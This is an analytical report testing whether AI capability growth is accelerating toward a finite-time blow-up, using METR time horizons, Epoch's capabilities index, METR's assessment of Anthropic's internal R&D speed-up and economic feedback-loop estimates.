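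A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. It doesn't cover every two-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained, that a computer can score them, and that the people METR times have little background knowledge of them. Two hours is therefore roughly what a new employee would need, and somebody who knew the project could be much quicker.

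### Doubling times from overlapping periods

In January, METR (2026) released a new version of the measure with 228 tasks instead of 170, and reported three doubling times. The last column of the table, calculated for this text, applies the quadratic-growth model's rule that the time left is 1/g, or 1.44 doubling times.

| Models included | Doubling time | Time left if p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 283 days |
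| Since 2023 | 131 days | 189 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 128 days |

A hyperbola would produce falling doubling times, but each of these periods contains the next one, so models released since 2024 count in all three rows. The table shows that growth has been faster since 2024 than before, but we can't tell from it whether growth is still speeding up.

Three Claude models allow a comparison of two separate one-year periods. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 12-hour tasks a year after that. The horizon rose about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. METR's January table lists Sonnet 3.7 at one hour, which would make the increases 15-fold and 12-fold. Proportional growth was no faster in the second year with either figure, although Anthropic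 cites these models as evidence that progress is accelerating.

In the pure quadratic-growth model, a 15-fold rise in a year leaves only 26 days until the blow-up, because 1/A has already fallen by fourteen-fifteenths. The horizon stayed finite throughout the next year, so an exponent of 2 is wrong for this measure. Weaker acceleration is harder to exclude because the middle measurement is uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Sonnet 3.7 runs from 32 to 106 minutes. At 32 minutes, the horizon would have risen eightfold in the first year and 22-fold in the second, which implies an exponent of about 1.16 (calculated for this text).

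The choice of tasks matters too. With METR's old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89, which would put the blow-up a month later. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, so it relied on estimates for the rest.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons without assuming that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. He found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through this easier range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and early 2025. Some of the faster growth since 2024 may therefore be due to how horizons are measured.

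### The blow-up due in April 2026

With a doubling time of 89 days, the quadratic-growth model predicts a blow-up 128 days later. The newest model in the January table was Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes. Counting from its release would have put the blow-up at the start of April 2026. This date is generous to the quadratic-growth model, because an average growth rate describes the middle of its period, and counting from the middle would have put the blow-up in the spring of 2025.

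The next Claude result fitted the hyperbola well. Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5 and had a horizon of about 12 hours. For that date, the hyperbola gives 12.4 hours and an exponential with an 89-day doubling time gives 9.4 (calculated for this report). But the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 alone ran from about three to twelve hours, so the match means little. In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. The 320-minute figure predates that correction.

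METR then ran out of hard tasks just as the two curves were separating. In mid-March, the quadratic curve would have reached 40 hours and the exponential just under 13. METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, while the models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people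 at scoring philosophical arguments. An infinite time horizon would have produced very different results, at least on the tasks with clear answers.

The quadratic model also fails with longer estimates of the doubling time. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which an AI model succeeds four times out of five. Anthropic gave an estimate of roughly four months in June. With p = 2, a four-month doubling time leaves just under six months before the curve becomes infinite, so by METR's November update the doubling time should have shrunk to days or a few weeks.

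An exponent of 1.39, the central estimate in Chan et al.'s working paper, is harder to rule out with this test. In June, the curve would still have had 15 months to go before reaching infinity, and by late November the doubling time would have fallen only from 4 to about 2.5 months. METR compared a hyperbola with an exponential on models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. But most of the models that people now cite as evidence of acceleration were released later.

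### One step or a smooth curve

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index behaves like a logarithm. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch's data to estimate that multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points. By that estimate, a tenfold increase adds about 15 points.

Epoch found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. A later analysis, with data up to September 2026, found a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The index has therefore risen at a roughly steady pace since the speed-up in 2024.

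A smooth hyperbola would have kept speeding up. The index is logarithmic, so its points per year are proportional to the growth rate of the underlying capability. Under any hyperbola, whatever the exponent, that rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the curve reaches infinity. Suppose Epoch's slower and faster periods were centred two years apart, the second in early 2025. A hyperbola that matched the speeds of both periods would reach infinity in spring 2027, and it would have added about 32 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra instead of 17 (calculated for this text).

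The record could still fit a gentler hyperbola. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024. The four models' scores imply speeds of 9.5, 11.5 and 16 points a year in successive periods, and extending that pattern puts the blow-up around 2029. But if o1's score were two points higher, the middle speed would drop to 8.5 and the steady acceleration would disappear.

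The usual explanation for a single step is the arrival of reasoning models such as o1, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The online essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the time horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and attributes the change to this kind of training. Reinforcement learning used very little computing power at first. A company that spends 1 per cent of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold without buying more chips. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share, the compute spent on it can grow only about as fast as total compute, so the essay predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027.

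That explanation fits the size of the change better than its date, since Epoch's break in April 2024 came several months before o1. Either the date of the break is imprecise or something else contributed. The predicted slowdown was also not clearly visible by November 2026, though the forecast covers another year. For publicly released models, a step in 2024 followed by steady growth still describes Epoch's index better than a hyperbola about to reach infinity.

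In May 2026, AISI found that AI systems' ability to carry out cyber tasks on their own was rising faster than the trend since 2024. This skill is well suited to reinforcement learning because a cyberattack either works or it doesn't. A fast rise in one field like this can come from what developers choose to train, so it is weak evidence that AI research is speeding up. It does show that a steady average can hide rapid change in a particular ability.

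### Progress inside Anthropic

Public indices leave out models that companies have built but not released. From August to October 2026, METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, and it published its findings on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

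The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Anthropic's earlier estimates were below a sustained doubling. Mowshowitz cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from the documentation for Haiku 5.5. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding unreleased models to the data, so it isn't evidence that progress sped up between the two estimates.

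The unreleased models help distinguish a step from a curve. Mowshowitz argues that they rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos with an unchanged pace otherwise, though he accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could be read that way. METR examined three recent internal models, whose training runs ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. New models were therefore finishing every month or two, but the runs may have overlapped, so the generation time could be longer.

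Still, two speeds aren't enough to distinguish a step from a hyperbola. The periods before and after October 2025 are centred about 16 months apart. A hyperbola with a 1.9-fold difference in speed between them would reach infinity in autumn 2027, or anywhere from around the end of 2026 to late 2028 across METR's confidence interval (calculated for this text). The two explanations will soon predict different speeds. By April 2027, Anthropic would be progressing about six times as fast as before October 2025 if progress followed the 1.9-fold hyperbola, but still about twice as fast if there had been a single step.

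METR cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. It also noted that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. But automating more research could speed up progress further.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says "it's hard to say exactly how much".

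### Estimating the feedback ratio

METR's figures allow a rough estimate of the feedback ratio x, AI's contribution to progress relative to that of human research. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. If the pace doubled, from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and everything else for the remaining 1.2, so x is about 0.67. With a pace of 1.3 it would be 0.23, and with a pace of 3 it would be 1.14. (These ratios, like the other figures in this subsection, are calculated for this text.)

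If the mixed equation of human and AI research held from October 2026, an x of 0.67 would leave 1.3 human-only doublings before the blow-up. That is about eight months if software efficiency would double every six months without AI's help. The range for x gives 5 to 15 months. These times come from the model, which assumes that ideas don't get harder to find and that new AI models take no time to train.

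However, the equation doesn't fit the recent past very well. Run backwards from October 2026, it puts x at 0.11 a year earlier and gives an average speed-up of about 1.3 over that year, less than the 1.9 in Anthropic's index. The acceleration was more abrupt than steadily growing feedback would produce, which is some evidence for a jump. But METR's overall range starts at 1.3, so the mismatch is not conclusive.

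The estimate also depends on what counts as progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute and roughly threefold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency, which implies that compute supplied more than half of the earlier progress. If compute kept growing at the same rate while total progress doubled, algorithms must have improved more than three times as fast as before. The feedback ratio for software alone would then be about 1.3.

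Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, also must assume how fast "uplift minus one" doubles. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up research, so uplift minus one is x. If x doubled at fixed intervals, its growth would keep accelerating, but x would never become infinite. Starting at 0.67 and doubling every six months, x would be 2.7 after one year and 11 after two. In the mixed equation, each doubling of x takes less time than the last because x itself makes capability grow faster.

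### Automated work and faster research

Companies more often report how much of their work AI does. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In September, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

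These shares don't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If Claude took as long as a person, the share could reach 100 per cent with no speed-up. A company can also automate work that it would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced a class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without Claude.

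Self-reports have a similar problem. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. In informal polls in October, staff using the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times the level without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company equally. Even if accurate, the answers could be consistent with METR's estimate. A 12-fold gain on 55 per cent of the work and none on the rest would make the company only twice as fast (calculated for this text).

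*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the extent of automation from its effect on progress. It recommends that companies track several measures together, including how researchers use their time, how they split spending between people and computing power, and how people perform with and without AI in controlled trials.

OpenAI's measurements mostly concern the extent. For example, its coding agents do 3.1 workdays per human workday, though Li and colleagues note that OpenAI warns in its report of confounding from increased computing power. In September 2026, the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

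OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This could mean the agents have become much more useful, but it is also a large increase in an input. The more input a given speed-up required, the weaker the returns.

A small test by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), suggests that the parts of research beyond engineering remain hard for AI. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol turned out similarly. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but METR found the same weakness when it asked models to design evaluations.

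### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, calculate how strong the feedback must be for progress to accelerate without growth in human labour or computing power. They multiply three quantities, and the feedback loop sustains itself if the product is above 1.

The first is the returns ratio, where research effort includes computing power as well as labour. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. The second, the effect of efficiency on capability, is the 6.5 index points mentioned above. There is almost no direct evidence for the third, the effect of capability on research effort. The product of the three exceeds 1 only if each extra index point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

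The authors estimate the actual gain per point from Claude models. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Sonnet 3.7, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If researchers have since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point has raised productivity by about 9 per cent. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the feedback appears too weak to sustain itself.

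The margin is less certain than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of yearly progress in algorithmic efficiency. The lowest are 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models, and the highest is tenfold. The table, calculated for this report, varies only this assumption.

| Yearly rise in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
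|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With a tenfold rise, 9 per cent per point would be enough. If productivity had really doubled rather than quadrupled, the figure would be only 4 per cent per point, which is below every threshold in the table.

The authors also expect the gain per point to increase, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The October polls also suggest an increase, since staff reported twice the productivity they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If that doubling were real and came from fewer than 4.5 index points of improvement, the gain per point would be above the 15 per cent threshold (calculated for this text). In a note on the paper, two of its authors at METR call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and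 rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also start and then run out, which the paper calls a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and even unlimited improvement to it could only double the overall efficiency.

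Some of Anthropic's most impressive results are of this kind. In one of its standard tests, Claude has to make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. In another experiment, Claude agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap on a safety research problem, while two researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

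### Two readings of the same year

Ramez Naam thinks benchmarks greatly overstate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. From June to October 2026, the length of real research task that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's trend implied. Naam blames the choice of benchmark tasks, which favours work that a computer can mark and leaves out much of the mess of real projects.

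Success rates on real work also have a selection problem, because people give AI harder tasks as it improves. This can hold down the success rate even while the AI's ability rises. Anthropic warns that such shifts affect its own success figures. Four months is also a short period. Still, Naam's evidence is closer than a benchmark score to what the feedback loop depends on, and METR's finding that models are weak at judgement supports him.

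Mowshowitz sees the same year as the start of the acceleration. He points out that METR's staff found a speed-up of about twofold when they had not expected a substantial one, and that Anthropic's progress was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. He writes that a naive extrapolation would put fully automated AI research less than a year away. However, METR's finding of no major bottleneck covered only the next 12 months, and METR had little confidence in it, having changed its view several times during the investigation.

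The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic and METR investigated only Anthropic. Anthropic could be speeding up on well-defined tasks while OpenAI's agents improve slowly at messy ones. METR's interviews offer a possible explanation: Anthropic's staff said research was advancing mainly through people working with AI assistance, and METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training new models by itself.

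More data from the companies could narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomised trials to measure how much a more capable model adds to research productivity. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. McCandlish has said that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing.
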